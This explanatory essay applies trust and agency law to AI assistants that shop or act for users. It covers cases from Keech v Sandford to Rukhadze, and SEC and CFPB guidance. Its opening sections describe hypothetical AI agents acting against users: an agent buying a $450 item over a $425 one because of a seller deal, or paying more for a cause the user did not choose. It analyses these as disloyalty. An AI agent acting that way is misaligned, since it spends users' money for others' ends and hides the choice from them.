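# Fiduciary duties of AI assistants that act for users whose preferences are hard to know

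## What a fiduciary is and who the parties are when an AI assistant acts for a user

A fiduciary is a person or firm that has undertaken to act for someone else and must put their interests first. Lawyers, trustees, investment advisers and company directors are the usual examples. The term also covers a daughter who pays an ageing parent's bills and a bank that runs a pension fund. Both have power over someone else's affairs, and that person cannot easily supervise how they use it.

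AI assistants have begun to do some of the same work. An AI assistant advises a user or acts for them, and is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. An assistant that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser is usually called an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025 as a watershed. Operator could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights by typing and clicking in a browser, much as a person would.

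A user who hands a task to an AI assistant runs two risks. The assistant can guess wrongly what the user wants, or the company behind it can gain from a choice that is worse for the user. Lawyers have dealt with both problems in human representatives for centuries, under trust law and agency law, and much of the debate about AI assistants uses terms from those fields.

### Trustees, legal agents and the people they serve

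A trustee holds and manages property for another person, the beneficiary. *Managing Someone Else's Money*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives the example of an imaginary woman, Rose, who worries that illness will leave her unable to pay her bills. She signs a living trust, moves her money and property into it, and names a relative or friend as trustee. Once she can no longer decide for herself, the trustee decides what to spend and how to invest.

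Under the law of agency, a legal agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Both must agree to the arrangement, and the legal agent works under the principal's control. Someone who sends a colleague to buy supplies is a principal, and so is a client who instructs a lawyer. The arrangement is also common in family life. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau released its guides, about 22 million people aged 60 or older had signed a power of attorney, a document that appoints someone to make financial decisions for them.

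A principal can give new instructions or end the relationship, but Rose can do neither once she is ill. The user of an AI assistant looks more like a principal because they give the orders. However, a user who delegates a purchase and never sees the alternatives depends on the assistant much as Rose depends on her trustee.

### What a fiduciary owes

The duty of loyalty is the duty to serve the other person's interests rather than one's own or a third party's. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a buyer sends a legal agent to get 100 widgets for $10,000. The legal agent finds them for $9,000, bills the buyer for $10,000 and keeps the difference. He has broken the duty even though the buyer paid the price she expected, because the saving belonged to her. According to Kolt, loyalty also bars a legal agent from helping the other side in a deal, competing with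 the principal, or using the principal's confidential information for his own purposes.

The duty of care, which trust lawyers call prudence, requires a fiduciary to be reasonably informed and to act with reasonable skill and diligence. A trustee can breach it without stealing anything. For Rose's trustee, it means listing what she owns and owes, keeping her house insured, paying her taxes on time and cancelling policies she does not need.

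A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when they gain from a choice that may be worse for the person they serve. In the CFPB's example of a possible conflict, Rose needs home insurance, and her trustee buys it from the trustee's own spouse without looking at other insurers. The spouse's policy might be the best on the market, but the trustee didn't check, so the case raises a question of care as well as loyalty. The CFPB advises family trustees to avoid conflicts of interest and even the appearance of one.

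Investment advisers work under a more permissive rule. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, states in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) that an adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it so that the client can give informed consent. The rule covers any interest that might tilt the advice "consciously or unconsciously", so it applies even to advisers who sincerely believe their advice is unbiased.

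Informed consent means agreeing to a conflict of interest after the fiduciary has disclosed the material facts. For example, an adviser may send a client's trades through a broker in the same corporate group if the adviser explains the connection and the client agrees. Saying only that the firm has "conflicts" is too vague, and a blanket waiver of all conflicts is ineffective even if the client is sophisticated. In the SEC's view, consent stops the conflict from being a breach in itself, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest, including when trading through the affiliated broker.

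### The user, the developer, the deployer and the seller

When Rose's trustee buys insurance, the parties involved are Rose, the trustee and the insurer. An AI assistant usually involves more companies. The developer trains the model. The deployer, which may be the same firm, offers the assistant to users. The seller is on the other side of the transaction and is called the third party in agency law. These companies differ in their powers and possible sources of income.

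| Party | What it controls | How money reaches or leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the budget, the personal details the assistant receives | Pays for the purchase, and sometimes a subscription |
| Developer | The model's training and the general rules about whose instructions it follows | Can charge users or deployers for access, or take payment from sellers |
| Deployer | The assistant's standing instructions, its tools, the range of sellers it searches | Can charge users, take commissions or fees from sellers, or sell its own goods |
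| Seller | Price, stock, delivery terms, whether to deal with AI agents at all | Earns from the sale, and may pay the developer or deployer to favour its product |

A product or service whose seller pays in this way is a sponsored option. The payment gives the developer or deployer a reason to favor that seller, and the deployer can do so through its standing instructions to the model. These instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, are text that the deployer adds to the user's request, usually out of the user's sight. Riedl and Desai point out that models generally give the system prompt priority over what the user types. They read the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, as ranking the platform's instructions first, those of the business building on the model second, and the user's third.

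That order is acceptable in a shop's own chatbot. In one example from the same document, an assistant answers a question about a competitor's product by offering to describe the shop's similar one, and few customers would expect anything else from a shop. Riedl and Desai worry about the same instruction in a platform's shopping assistant, whose users think it is acting for them.

Developers can influence a purchase without being paid to. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that must buy a phonograph for under $500 and finds two sellers with identical products. It buys from the more expensive one because that seller has pledged to end animal cruelty, which fits values the model acquired in training. The user has then paid extra for a cause that the developer's training favoured and the user did not choose. Riedl and Desai count this as a failure of loyalty, even though it is not a conflict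 of interest in the sense above, because nobody profits.

The software itself does not easily fit the role of a disloyal agent. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. He is concerned that private, for-profit corporations build the most advanced agents, and that users may not know what conflicts of interest come with them. Scholars disagree about whether the developer, the deployer or nobody owes the user a fiduciary duty.

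### Why a user's preferences are hard to know

Even a company with no stake in the outcome would have trouble serving its users well, because it has to work out what they want.

Instructions are incomplete. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who asks a legal agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a carrier, so the legal agent must pick one. Suppose the principal also sets a $100 limit and a 10 a.m. deadline, and the options are UPS at $95 and the US Postal Service at $75. A legal agent who knows of recent problems with the mail can reasonably spend the extra $20. If he spends $150, he has probably exceeded his authority and must pay the $50 over the limit himself. The law fills such gaps with implied authority, the power to do what the legal agent reasonably understands the task to require.

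An AI agent has to bridge the same gap. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, as an example of software exceeding its user's wishes. Even if the agent can safely assume that the user wants groceries at the best price, that doesn't settle whether it should pay a very high price for eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu or leave the user with none, and the user hasn't said. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says more generally that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, an AI system will often push that thing to an extreme.

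Some of the gaps are deliberate. A principal may leave a decision open because the legal agent knows more, or because nobody can foresee what will come up. For example, a person who asks for "somewhere nice for dinner" is delegating the choice of restaurant as well as the booking.

What people want also changes. The SEC expects an adviser who has a continuing relationship with an ordinary investor to keep the client's profile up to date, and says that retirement or a change in marital status could call for new questions. An adviser who gives advice only once has no such obligation. An assistant that remembers a user's habits from last year is in the position of the continuing adviser, but it may never learn that the user has retired or divorced.

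Clients may also give inaccurate information about themselves. An investor may overstate her experience or hide a debt. The SEC says that an adviser who has made a reasonable inquiry may generally rely on what the client provides, and is not at fault if the client misled him. The resulting advice may still not suit the client's real circumstances.

Acting for a user is even harder when the user has no preference to report. Someone buying a kettle may never have considered whether delivery two days sooner is worth a few dollars. If the assistant asks, the user will give an answer, but may be making it up on the spot, and might have answered differently if the question had been worded differently. If the assistant guesses, its choice can leave the user worse off than another would have, even though the guess is not exactly wrong about the user's wishes, since the user had none on this point.

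Finally, what people ask for can differ from what is good for them. The SEC ties the adviser's duty to the client's best interest in light of the client's own objectives, so a cautious saver who asks for a speculative product presents a difficulty because her request conflicts with her objective. The CFPB tells trustees to follow Rose's written directions even when they have good intentions for doing something else. Kolt notes a related question from Deborah DeMott, a scholar of agency law, about whether a legal agent may disregard a known preference that doesn't affect the principal's finances when he thinks acting on it would be misguided. A duty to serve "the user's interests" is similarly ambiguous, because the phrase can mean the user's wishes or the user's welfare.

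An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can ask. Agency law sometimes requires a legal agent to seek clarification, but each question takes the principal's time, and Kolt observes that too many questions undermine the point of delegating. For example, a user whose shopping assistant checks every detail still has to make all the shopping decisions.

### One purchase with two possible causes

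In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human legal agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

The assistant might also choose the $450 seller without any deal, because that seller delivers sooner and the assistant wrongly inferred that the user was in a hurry. Riedl and Desai do not consider this case. It is an honest error, meaning a wrong judgment about another person's interests made without a conflict of interest.

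In both cases, the user sees the right item at $450, a price under the limit, and loses $25. Riedl and Desai rely on banks as a protection against mistakes, since banks can often reverse a card payment when an AI agent buys the wrong item or pays an unacceptable price. But a user who is content with the purchase has no reason to complain. Even a user who later finds the $425 offer learns little from it, because paying more doesn't prove disloyalty, as the choice of UPS over the Postal Service showed. The SEC also tells advisers that getting the best value for a client involves more than minimising cost. To find the cause, someone would need the deployer's contract with the seller, the system prompt, and perhaps a record of how the assistant reached its choice, none of which the user normally has.

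The two causes can also combine. If the deployer earns a commission from sellers who happen to deliver fast, and adjusts the assistant over time towards whatever raises revenue, the assistant might often infer that users want fast delivery. Each inference would look like an ordinary guess about the user, and the system prompt would contain no instruction to favour anyone. The SEC's phrase about unconscious influence describes human advisers, but it addresses a similar difficulty.

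Courts have long judged self-serving conduct and honest error by different standards, which makes the hidden cause of the $450 purchase matter a good deal. Three questions follow:

1. How does the law tell the two failures apart, and why does it treat them differently?
2. Do those standards fit an AI assistant that must guess at much of what its user wants?
3. How do developers, deployers and regulators handle the conflict when a company's revenue depends on a choice that may be worse for the user?

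## Court decisions that separate self-serving conduct from honest mistakes

When a beneficiary sues a trustee, the court asks whether the trustee had a personal stake in the transaction or profited from the role before it considers the quality of the decision. Either can be legitimate if the terms of the trust allowed it, a court approved it, or a beneficiary who knew the material facts agreed to it. Without such permission, the beneficiary can undo the transaction or claim the trustee's profit, even if the price was fair and the trustee meant well.

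Courts apply a more lenient test to a trustee who had no conflict of interest. They ask whether he used reasonable care, given what he knew or should have found out at the time, and whether any carelessness caused a loss. If he was careful, he owes nothing, however badly the decision turned out.

### The lease of Romford market

Lawyers usually trace the strict part of this scheme to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child and asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit. The landlord refused, partly because a child could not make the binding promises he wanted from a tenant. The trustee then took the new lease in his own name. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits he had made from it. An order to hand over profits, called an account of profits, doesn't require the victim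 to have lost anything.

The child in *Keech* had lost nothing that the court could identify, since the landlord would not have granted the child a lease anyway. Lord King made no finding of fraud, and he admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he worried that if trustees could keep a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries. A trustee who wants the lease has little reason to argue with the landlord, and a court cannot easily find out later how hard he argued.

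American courts apply similar reasoning under the no-further-inquiry rule. Once the beneficiary proves an unauthorised conflict, the court does not examine whether the deal was a good one. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) quotes an Ohio court that explained the practice in 1875 as "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American case law, applies the rule to the plainest kind of self-dealing. A trustee with power to sell trust property may not sell it to himself, even in good faith and at a fair price (quoted in Baron, 1998, *Self-Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause*).

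### Honest fiduciaries who had to pay

The rule is at its harshest in the House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), which most lawyers know as *Boardman v Phipps* (1967). A family trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in Lester & Harris, a private company. Boardman, the trustees' solicitor, worked with Tom Phipps, a beneficiary who chaired the family's own business and relied on Boardman in complicated matters.

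The two men thought the company was badly run and shareholders would gain if someone reorganised it and sold some of its assets. The plan needed more shares than the trust had, and the trust declined to buy them. It had no spare money, and its trustees would have needed a court's permission for the purchase. Boardman and Phipps therefore bought the shares for themselves, at their own risk, using information they had acquired while representing the trust. The plan made a considerable profit for them and for every other shareholder, including the trust.

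Tom's brother John, also a beneficiary, sued. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that Boardman and Tom Phipps had to account for the profit on their own shares. The judges approved a generous allowance for the work that had produced it. None of the judges doubted the men's honesty, and the trust had gained from their actions.

The judges disagreed about whether there was a conflict of interest. Lord Cohen, in the majority, pointed out that the trustees might have asked Boardman whether to seek the court's permission to buy the shares, and that he could not have advised them impartially while hoping to buy the shares himself. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, thought a conflict counted only if a reasonable person would see a real possibility of one. He saw none because the trustees did not intend to buy. His dissent did not change the general rule. A passage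 in the published digest of *Phipps v Boardman* treats the ban on profits as part of a wider ban on positions where duty and interest may conflict.

*Boardman* shows that the law separates decisions by whether the person making them had a conflict of interest, not by whether their motives were good. The solicitor had excellent motives but had to pay because he stood to gain. If he had resented his clients but recommended the same plan and bought no shares, there would have been no profit for anyone to claim.

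The men could have kept their profit if they had obtained informed consent, and they tried to get it by telling two of the three trustees what they were doing and writing to the beneficiaries. The third trustee, an elderly widow, was too ill to take part. The trial judge found that John had not received enough information to give valid consent, so the outcome depended partly on the contents of a letter. Full disclosure would have been easy for Boardman and would have let the people he served decide whether to share the risk, though its absence may seem a thin basis for taking away a large profit.

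### Who can permit a conflict

American statutes include these permissions. Section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that most US states have adopted in some form, requires a trustee to administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If a trustee enters into a transaction for his own account, or one that otherwise involves a conflict between his personal and fiduciary interests, an affected beneficiary can cancel it but the trustee cannot. The beneficiary loses this right if the terms of the trust authorised the transaction, a court approved it, the beneficiary consented to it or later ratified it, the beneficiary waited too long to sue, or the trustee made the contract before becoming, or thinking of becoming, trustee.

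The Code is less strict when the trustee deals with someone close to him. If he buys from his spouse, a sibling or a company in which he has a significant interest, section 802 presumes a conflict, but he can rebut the presumption. It helps if he can show that the price was fair and the terms were like those a stranger would have offered. Rose's trustee, who bought her home insurance from his spouse without looking elsewhere, could therefore try to defend the purchase, but he could not have done so if he had sold her the policy himself.

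Professional trustees have won further exceptions. A trustee may take reasonable pay, and a bank that acts as trustee may deposit the trust's money with itself, if the arrangement is fair to the beneficiaries. A trustee can also invest in a mutual fund that pays the trustee's affiliate for other services, if the investment is prudent and the trustee reports the payments. When voting the trust's shares, a trustee must act in the beneficiaries' "best interests", a phrase that an article on JD Supra criticises as a downgrade from acting solely in their interests. The strict rule is thus a default with many exceptions, which banks and other regular players know.

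### Carelessness without disloyalty

In *Boardman* the judges had to decide how far liability extends to people who acted honestly. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the Court of Appeal considered a claimant's argument that a careless fiduciary had been disloyal.

Mothew, a solicitor, acted for both the buyers of a home and the building society that was lending them money for it. The society wanted to know whether the buyers were paying the rest of the price without further borrowing, and Mothew reported that they were. He knew they were using an overdraft but had not connected it with the question, so he misled the society unwittingly. The society sued him for breach of trust.

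In Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew, Lord Justice Millett defined a fiduciary's distinguishing obligation as loyalty and held that a breach of it means disloyalty or infidelity. He said that "mere incompetence is not enough" and that a servant who does his incompetent best for his master is still faithful. Mothew, the society's solicitor, could be liable for negligence, but the society then had to show that his mistake had caused its loss. It could not avoid that burden by calling the mistake a breach of fiduciary duty.

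*Mothew* also shows that motive can matter. The solicitor acted for two clients whose interests might conflict, which is ordinarily a breach unless both give informed consent. Building societies and house buyers in England often consent to share a solicitor. The solicitor must then still serve both in good faith, but he breaches that duty only if he deliberately favours one of them. An unintentional mistake that helps the buyers falls under the duty of care instead. In a similar later case, *Leeds and Holbeck Building Society v Arthur and Cole* (2001), the court required proof that the solicitor had consciously withheld something he knew he should disclose.

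Consent therefore affects both whether a conflict is a breach and what a claimant has to prove. Boardman lacked valid consent, so John Phipps had to show only that Boardman was a fiduciary and had profited from his position. When a fiduciary has permission to serve two clients, a claimant has to prove what the fiduciary intended, which is much harder.

Under the standard of care in section 804 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee must administer the trust as a prudent person would, with reasonable care, skill and caution, and in light of the trust's purposes and circumstances. Langbein notes that the law holds professionals to a higher standard than amateurs. A bank with an investment department must act as a prudent bank would, while a nephew who agreed to help out need only act as a prudent amateur would.

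Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a companion statute on investment, courts judge compliance by the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision, not with hindsight. If a trustee researched a share properly and the company later collapsed, the collapse is not evidence of carelessness. Courts therefore pay a good deal of attention to how the trustee decided. Langbein quotes a treatise's advice to trustees that the process may be almost as important as the decision itself, and adds that courts tend to hold poor records against the trustee who kept them.

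### What each trustee owes

The remedies can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a trust has to sell a piece of land with a market value of 100 to pay its taxes. The trustee has the power to sell the land, but no one has given him permission to buy it himself.

| What the trustee does | Trust's loss on the sale | Trustee's profit | Trustee owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the land himself for 100 and resells it for 130 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
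| Buys the land himself for 90 and resells it for 130 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Carelessly sells it to a stranger for 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Carefully sells it to a stranger for 100, and the price then rises to 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys the land himself for 100 and resells it for 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One trustee buys land from the trust at a fair price of 100, and another carefully sells trust land to a stranger for 100. In both cases the land's value later rises to 130. The trustee who bought the land owes the trust 30, and the other owes nothing. Both trusts received the same amount, so the 30 cannot be compensation for a loss. It is a gain that the law does not allow a trustee to keep.

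Section 1002 of the Uniform Trust Code makes a trustee in breach liable for the larger of two sums: the amount needed to restore the trust to where it would have been without the breach, or his profit from the breach. If the breach cost the trust 10 and earned him 40, he owes 40, not 50. Under Section 1003, a trustee who committed no breach is not liable for a fall in value or a missed gain. He must still hand over any profit he made from administering the trust, such as an unexpected commission from a supplier.

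A trustee who still owned the land would face a different order. The beneficiary could cancel the sale, and the trustee would return the land and get his 100 back. If the price had fallen to 80, no sensible beneficiary would cancel, and the trustee would bear the loss. In effect, a trustee who buys trust property gives the beneficiary a free option to take the gain if the price rises and leave the loss with the trustee if it falls.

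### Terms and statutes that excuse a trustee

A person who sets up a trust can soften the trustees' duty of care in advance. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the trustees managed farmland for Paula Armitage, who was 17 when the trust began and later complained about how they had run it. The trust contained an exculpatory clause, which excused each trustee from liability for loss or damage unless his "own actual fraud" had caused it.

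The Court of Appeal upheld the clause. Lord Justice Millett, who had also given the main judgment in *Mothew*, held that such a term could protect a trustee who was lazy, imprudent or even grossly negligent, but not one who was dishonest. He said that a trust cannot exist without an "irreducible core" of duties, which he limited to honesty and good faith. The settlor (the person who creates the trust) could therefore remove liability for failures of skill or prudence.

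Under Millett's definition, a trustee is dishonest if he does something he knows to be against the beneficiaries' interests, or is recklessly indifferent to whether it is. He is also dishonest if he sets out to benefit someone the trust was not meant to benefit, even if he gains nothing himself. Motive therefore matters in trust law. A trustee with no financial conflict can still be disloyal by knowingly acting against the person he serves, and an exculpatory clause will not protect him from liability.

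Similarly, under Section 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code, a clause in a trust cannot excuse a trustee's bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests. If the trustee drafted the clause, it is invalid unless he proves that it was fair and that he adequately explained it to the settlor. This requirement guards against, for example, a bank excusing itself from liability in the standard trust document it supplies to customers.

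The clause in *Armitage* referred to loss and damage. An account of profits concerns the trustee's gain, so a clause with that wording would not obviously let a trustee keep an unauthorised profit, even one made honestly. A settlor who wants to permit a conflict needs to do so expressly, as section 802 allows.

Under section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925, an English court may also relieve a trustee of all or part of his personal liability for a breach of trust if he "acted honestly and reasonably, and ought fairly to be excused". Honesty alone is not enough, and even a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably is excused only if the judge thinks it fair. The section can help someone who paid the wrong relative after taking proper legal advice. A careless trustee will struggle to show that he acted reasonably, and the section gives no one a right to keep a profit.

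Under *Armitage*, claimants must allege and prove fraud distinctly, and the court may not find fraud if the facts they allege are consistent with innocence. The user whose AI assistant chose the $450 seller would have trouble meeting that standard, because a wrong guess about delivery would explain the purchase equally well. Under the conflict rule, if a human fiduciary had made the purchase, proof of an undisclosed payment from the seller would be enough, and the court would not need to determine why he chose that seller. Whether a commercial go-between is a fiduciary at all is a separate dispute.

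### Should a conflicted trustee be able to defend the deal?

John Langbein, a legal historian at Yale, thinks the reasons for the strict rule no longer hold. He accepts that conflicts are dangerous and that trustees should serve beneficiaries' interests. Once a beneficiary proves a conflict, courts now conclusively presume that an unauthorised transaction is invalid. Langbein would change only this presumption, letting the trustee rebut it by proving that he entered the transaction prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. The trustee would also have to disclose the material facts in advance.

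Langbein's argument is partly historical. The English Court of Chancery settled the strict rule in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when it was very bad at establishing facts. Witnesses answered written questions drafted by lawyers, and no one cross-examined them in front of a judge. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the court's only judge, and he had many other jobs. In 1803 Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, said that no court was equal to finding out the truth in most such cases. Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about a long-running Chancery suit. Modern courts can order the parties to produce documents and can hear cross-examination. Trustees also keep far better records and must tell beneficiaries much more about what they are doing.

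His other main complaint is that the rule discourages trustees from doing things that would help. Suppose a trust has to sell a painting by Monet, and the trustee sends it to auction at Sotheby's, where museums and dealers from around the world will bid. If the trustee makes the highest bid, the trust gets more money than anyone else would have paid. Yet the beneficiary could later cancel the purchase or, if the trustee resold at a profit, claim the gain. A trustee who knows this will not bid, and the trust will receive less.

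In *In re Kilmer's Will*, a New York case from 1946, the executors had to sell some commercial property and had an offer above its appraised value. One executor, Ely, believed the retailer Woolworth would pay more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the property himself at the existing offer price if both buyers dropped out. Both buyers did, so Ely had to buy it. Years later, some of the beneficiaries asked the court to undo the sale. The judge had no doubt that everyone had acted in good faith and that the price was fair, but he ruled for the beneficiaries because a less honest executor might copy the arrangement. Langbein harshly criticizes this reasoning and calls Baron's endorsement of the decision gullible.

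In *In re Will of Gleeson*, an Illinois case from 1955, a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, Colbrook, was already her tenant on the farm, and he renewed his own lease for a year. He explained that good tenants were hard to find at short notice, and he told two of the beneficiaries in advance. The trust lost nothing, but the court still gave it the profits from his crop. In Langbein's view, the ruling encourages future trustees in Colbrook's position to leave the land unplanted.

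Langbein makes the same criticism of *Boardman*. The trust had refused to buy the shares, and the reorganisation would not have happened without the defendants' purchase. The court's order gave the trust a gain that the defendants had made on their own property. Langbein argues that the rule, which is meant to prevent unjust enrichment, unjustly enriched the trust.

He also compares the rule with the duty of prudence. Beneficiaries are often children, or too ill to watch a trustee closely, so careless management is as hard for them to detect as self-dealing. Yet no one concludes that courts should therefore refuse to hear a trustee's defence to a charge of imprudence. Company law once applied the trust rule to directors, but now regulates their conflicts of interest instead of forbidding them.

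Melanie Leslie of Cardozo School of Law replied in the same year with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* in the William & Mary Law Review, where she argues for keeping the rule that Langbein would relax.

There are good arguments for her side, and some appear in Langbein's own article. He concedes that an executor who wants to buy rural land at an auction has a reason not to "hustle around the county" for rival bidders. He mentions a trustee who knows there is oil under the land, and accepts that record-keeping has improved less among amateurs than among banks. In each situation the trustee holds the evidence, and a trial about fairness would let him present it selectively against a beneficiary who may not know what to ask for.

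The cost of litigation is also a reason to prefer the strict rule. A beneficiary has little to prove under that rule, whereas under Langbein's she might have to pay experts to argue about the value of a painting, and she might not recover the money. Langbein recognizes this problem and suggests that a trustee who could have asked a court for approval beforehand, but didn't, should pay the beneficiary's reasonable expenses.

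The possibility of advance approval weakens several of his examples. The trustee in the Monet example has months before the sale to ask a court for permission to bid. The court can approve a bid that would plainly help the trust, and it will decide before anyone knows whether the price will rise. The objection is weakest against *Gleeson*, because Colbrook had only fifteen days to seek approval. *Boardman* falls in between, because the defendants had time to disclose more, but one trustee could not be consulted and share negotiations could not be put on hold for a court ruling.

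Comparisons between trustees and company directors also have limits. When a director has a personal stake in a deal, the company usually has other directors who don't and can vote on it, and a shareholder who distrusts the board can sell their shares. A family trust often has only one trustee, and a beneficiary generally cannot leave.

Langbein has the better argument where an independent market sets the price and the trustee has told everyone what he is doing. The strict rule is easier to defend where only the trustee knows the alternatives. A court often cannot tell at the outset which kind of case it has, so which rule is better depends largely on how often honest conflicted deals occur compared with dishonest ones that look honest. Neither Langbein's cases nor the classic English ones can settle that, because people rarely litigate deals that pleased everybody or frauds that no one noticed.

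American law has moved some way towards Langbein's position for legal agents. Section 114(d) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute, provides that a careful legal agent who acts in the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits". A hostile commentary on JD Supra counts this among the successes of people who want to weaken the fiduciary principle. Treating legal agents differently makes some sense while the principal can still dismiss them, but many people sign a power of attorney so that it will work after they lose the capacity to do so.

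### The UK Supreme Court keeps the profit rule

In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd*, decided in March 2025, the UK Supreme Court declined to soften the English rule. The case concerned three men who worked in senior roles, some as directors, for a British Virgin Islands company and an English partnership. According to a note on the case by XXIV, a set of barristers' chambers, the business helped clients trace and recover their assets. The three men diverted a valuable opportunity for this kind of work to themselves.

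Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) puts the defendants' profits at around $170 million and reports that the trial court let them keep 25% in recognition of their work. Taylor Wessing's article on the case (2025) says they had to hand over $134 million. Three quarters of $170 million is $127.5 million, so the $170 million figure is probably rough.

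The men argued that a fiduciary should be able to keep a profit that he could have made without any breach of duty. For example, someone who might have resigned first and competed openly would no longer lose all his profit because he had started too early. Lawyers call this a "but for" test. The men accepted that adopting it would require the court to overrule *Boardman* and an earlier decision, *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver*.

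All seven UK Supreme Court justices dismissed the appeal in *Rukhadze* (2025). According to the court's press summary, Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, held that a fiduciary's profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it. The duty to hand it over is part of being a fiduciary. It does not require a separate wrong, and it is not compensation for a loss. Its main purpose is to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, which it does because they cannot escape it. If they could argue about what they might have earned honestly, some would take the risk. Lord Briggs thought that the allowance for work and skill already dealt with excessive harshness.

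The profit must still be linked to the position. A fiduciary who makes money after leaving has to account for it only if it came from the old relationship, for instance because he learned of the opportunity while he held the post.

The other three justices reached the same result for different reasons. *The nature of the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (Wilde, 2025) is about these divisions. Lord Leggatt thought the phrase "profit rule" misleading. In his view, a fiduciary must not use the principal's property, information or opportunities for himself, and an account of profits is a remedy for doing so. He applied a "but for" test by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the men had left the opportunity alone, in which case they would have earned nothing from it. The appellants wanted the comparison to assume that they had found a lawful way to earn the same money. Lord Burrows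 also regarded the account as a remedy for a wrong, and he saw good reasons of principle and policy for ignoring the lawful alternative.

*Rukhadze* is a weaker answer to Langbein than it may appear, because nobody claimed that taking the opportunity had served the companies' best interests, so the three men would have lost under his proposal as well. The difficult cases are those like *Boardman*, in which the fiduciary's profit and the beneficiary's gain came from the same honest plan. The court left the old rule in place for those cases, along with the allowance for the fiduciary's work. Lady Rose noted that Parliament had codified directors' duties in the Companies Act 2006 without relaxing them, and she thought any rethinking of the rule should be left to the legislature.

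## Court decisions on beneficiaries whose needs or wishes are unclear

Many disputes between trustees and beneficiaries don't involve a trustee profiting from his position, as the defendants in *Boardman* and *Rukhadze* did from theirs. A trustee may have to decide whether a widower needs help with his mortgage, or whether a daughter should have her share early, while knowing little about either of them. Because settlors can't foresee what their relatives will need, they often give the trustee a discretionary power to decide whether to pay, when and how much.

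Before using such a power, a trustee must find out what the beneficiary needs, which lawyers call the duty to inquire. He must also consider whatever else is relevant, take advice on matters he doesn't understand, and stay within the power the settlor gave him. Courts mainly review how a trustee reached his decision, and they replace it with their own only if he abused his discretion, so he is much safer if he can show afterwards that he took these steps.

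### Marsman v. Nasca

In *Marsman v. Nasca* (1991), the Massachusetts Appeals Court held that a trustee had failed to inquire into the needs of T. Frederik Marsman, a retired riding instructor. His wife, Sara, was wealthy and managed the couple's money. When she died in 1971, her will left a third of the remainder of her estate in trust for him.

The trustee had to pay Cappy the trust's income at least quarterly. After considering Cappy's other means of support, he could also pay out capital in his "sole and uncontrolled discretion" for Cappy's "comfortable support and maintenance". Anything left when Cappy died would go into a trust for Sally and her family. Sally was Sara's daughter from her first marriage. The trustee, James Farr, had been Sara's lawyer for many years and had drafted the will.

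The trust began with about $65,600. Cappy also got the couple's house in Wellesley, then worth $29,000. In 1972 he lost his job because of his age, married a woman named Margaret, and took out a $4,000 mortgage to pay bills. Farr knew about the mortgage because he had answered the bank's questions about it. Cappy's income the following year was $3,441, including $2,116 from the trust.

In February 1974, Cappy told Farr that business was at a standstill and he really needed some money. Farr replied that the will was "broad enough to permit a distribution of principal", enclosed a cheque for $300, and asked Cappy to explain in writing why he needed support. He also suggested that whenever Cappy received capital, Sally should receive twice as much, although the will had kept Cappy's trust separate from Sally's. Cappy never sent an explanation or asked for capital again, and the trial judge found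 that Farr had discouraged him. Farr did not investigate Cappy's finances or pay him any more capital until Cappy entered a nursing home in 1983.

By the autumn of 1974, Cappy's cheques were bouncing. He agreed with Sally that she would pay the mortgage, property taxes, insurance and major repairs, and would get the house when he died. Farr, the only lawyer involved, drew up the deed and billed Sally. He knew that Cappy was giving away the house so that he could keep living in it, but did not tell him that the trust's capital could pay for the house's upkeep. Cappy signed the deed exactly a year after signing a will, also drafted by Farr, that left the house to Margaret.

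Cappy kept the right to live in the house for life and was grateful to Farr. After Cappy died in 1987, Sally's widower, Richard Marlette, sent Margaret a notice to leave, again through Farr. Cappy's trust then held more than $80,000, more than it had started with.

Farr argued that he had no duty to learn about Cappy's finances and that Sara had wanted him to be wary of requests for capital. Dreben found no support for this in the will. "Comfortable support" meant the standard of living that had been normal for Cappy before he became a beneficiary, and Farr could not judge what that required without knowing what Cappy had. Even a trustee with unlimited discretion must be prudent and reasonable. Dreben added, quoting an older case, that such a trustee may not act from "a desire on the part of the trustee to be relieved from trouble".

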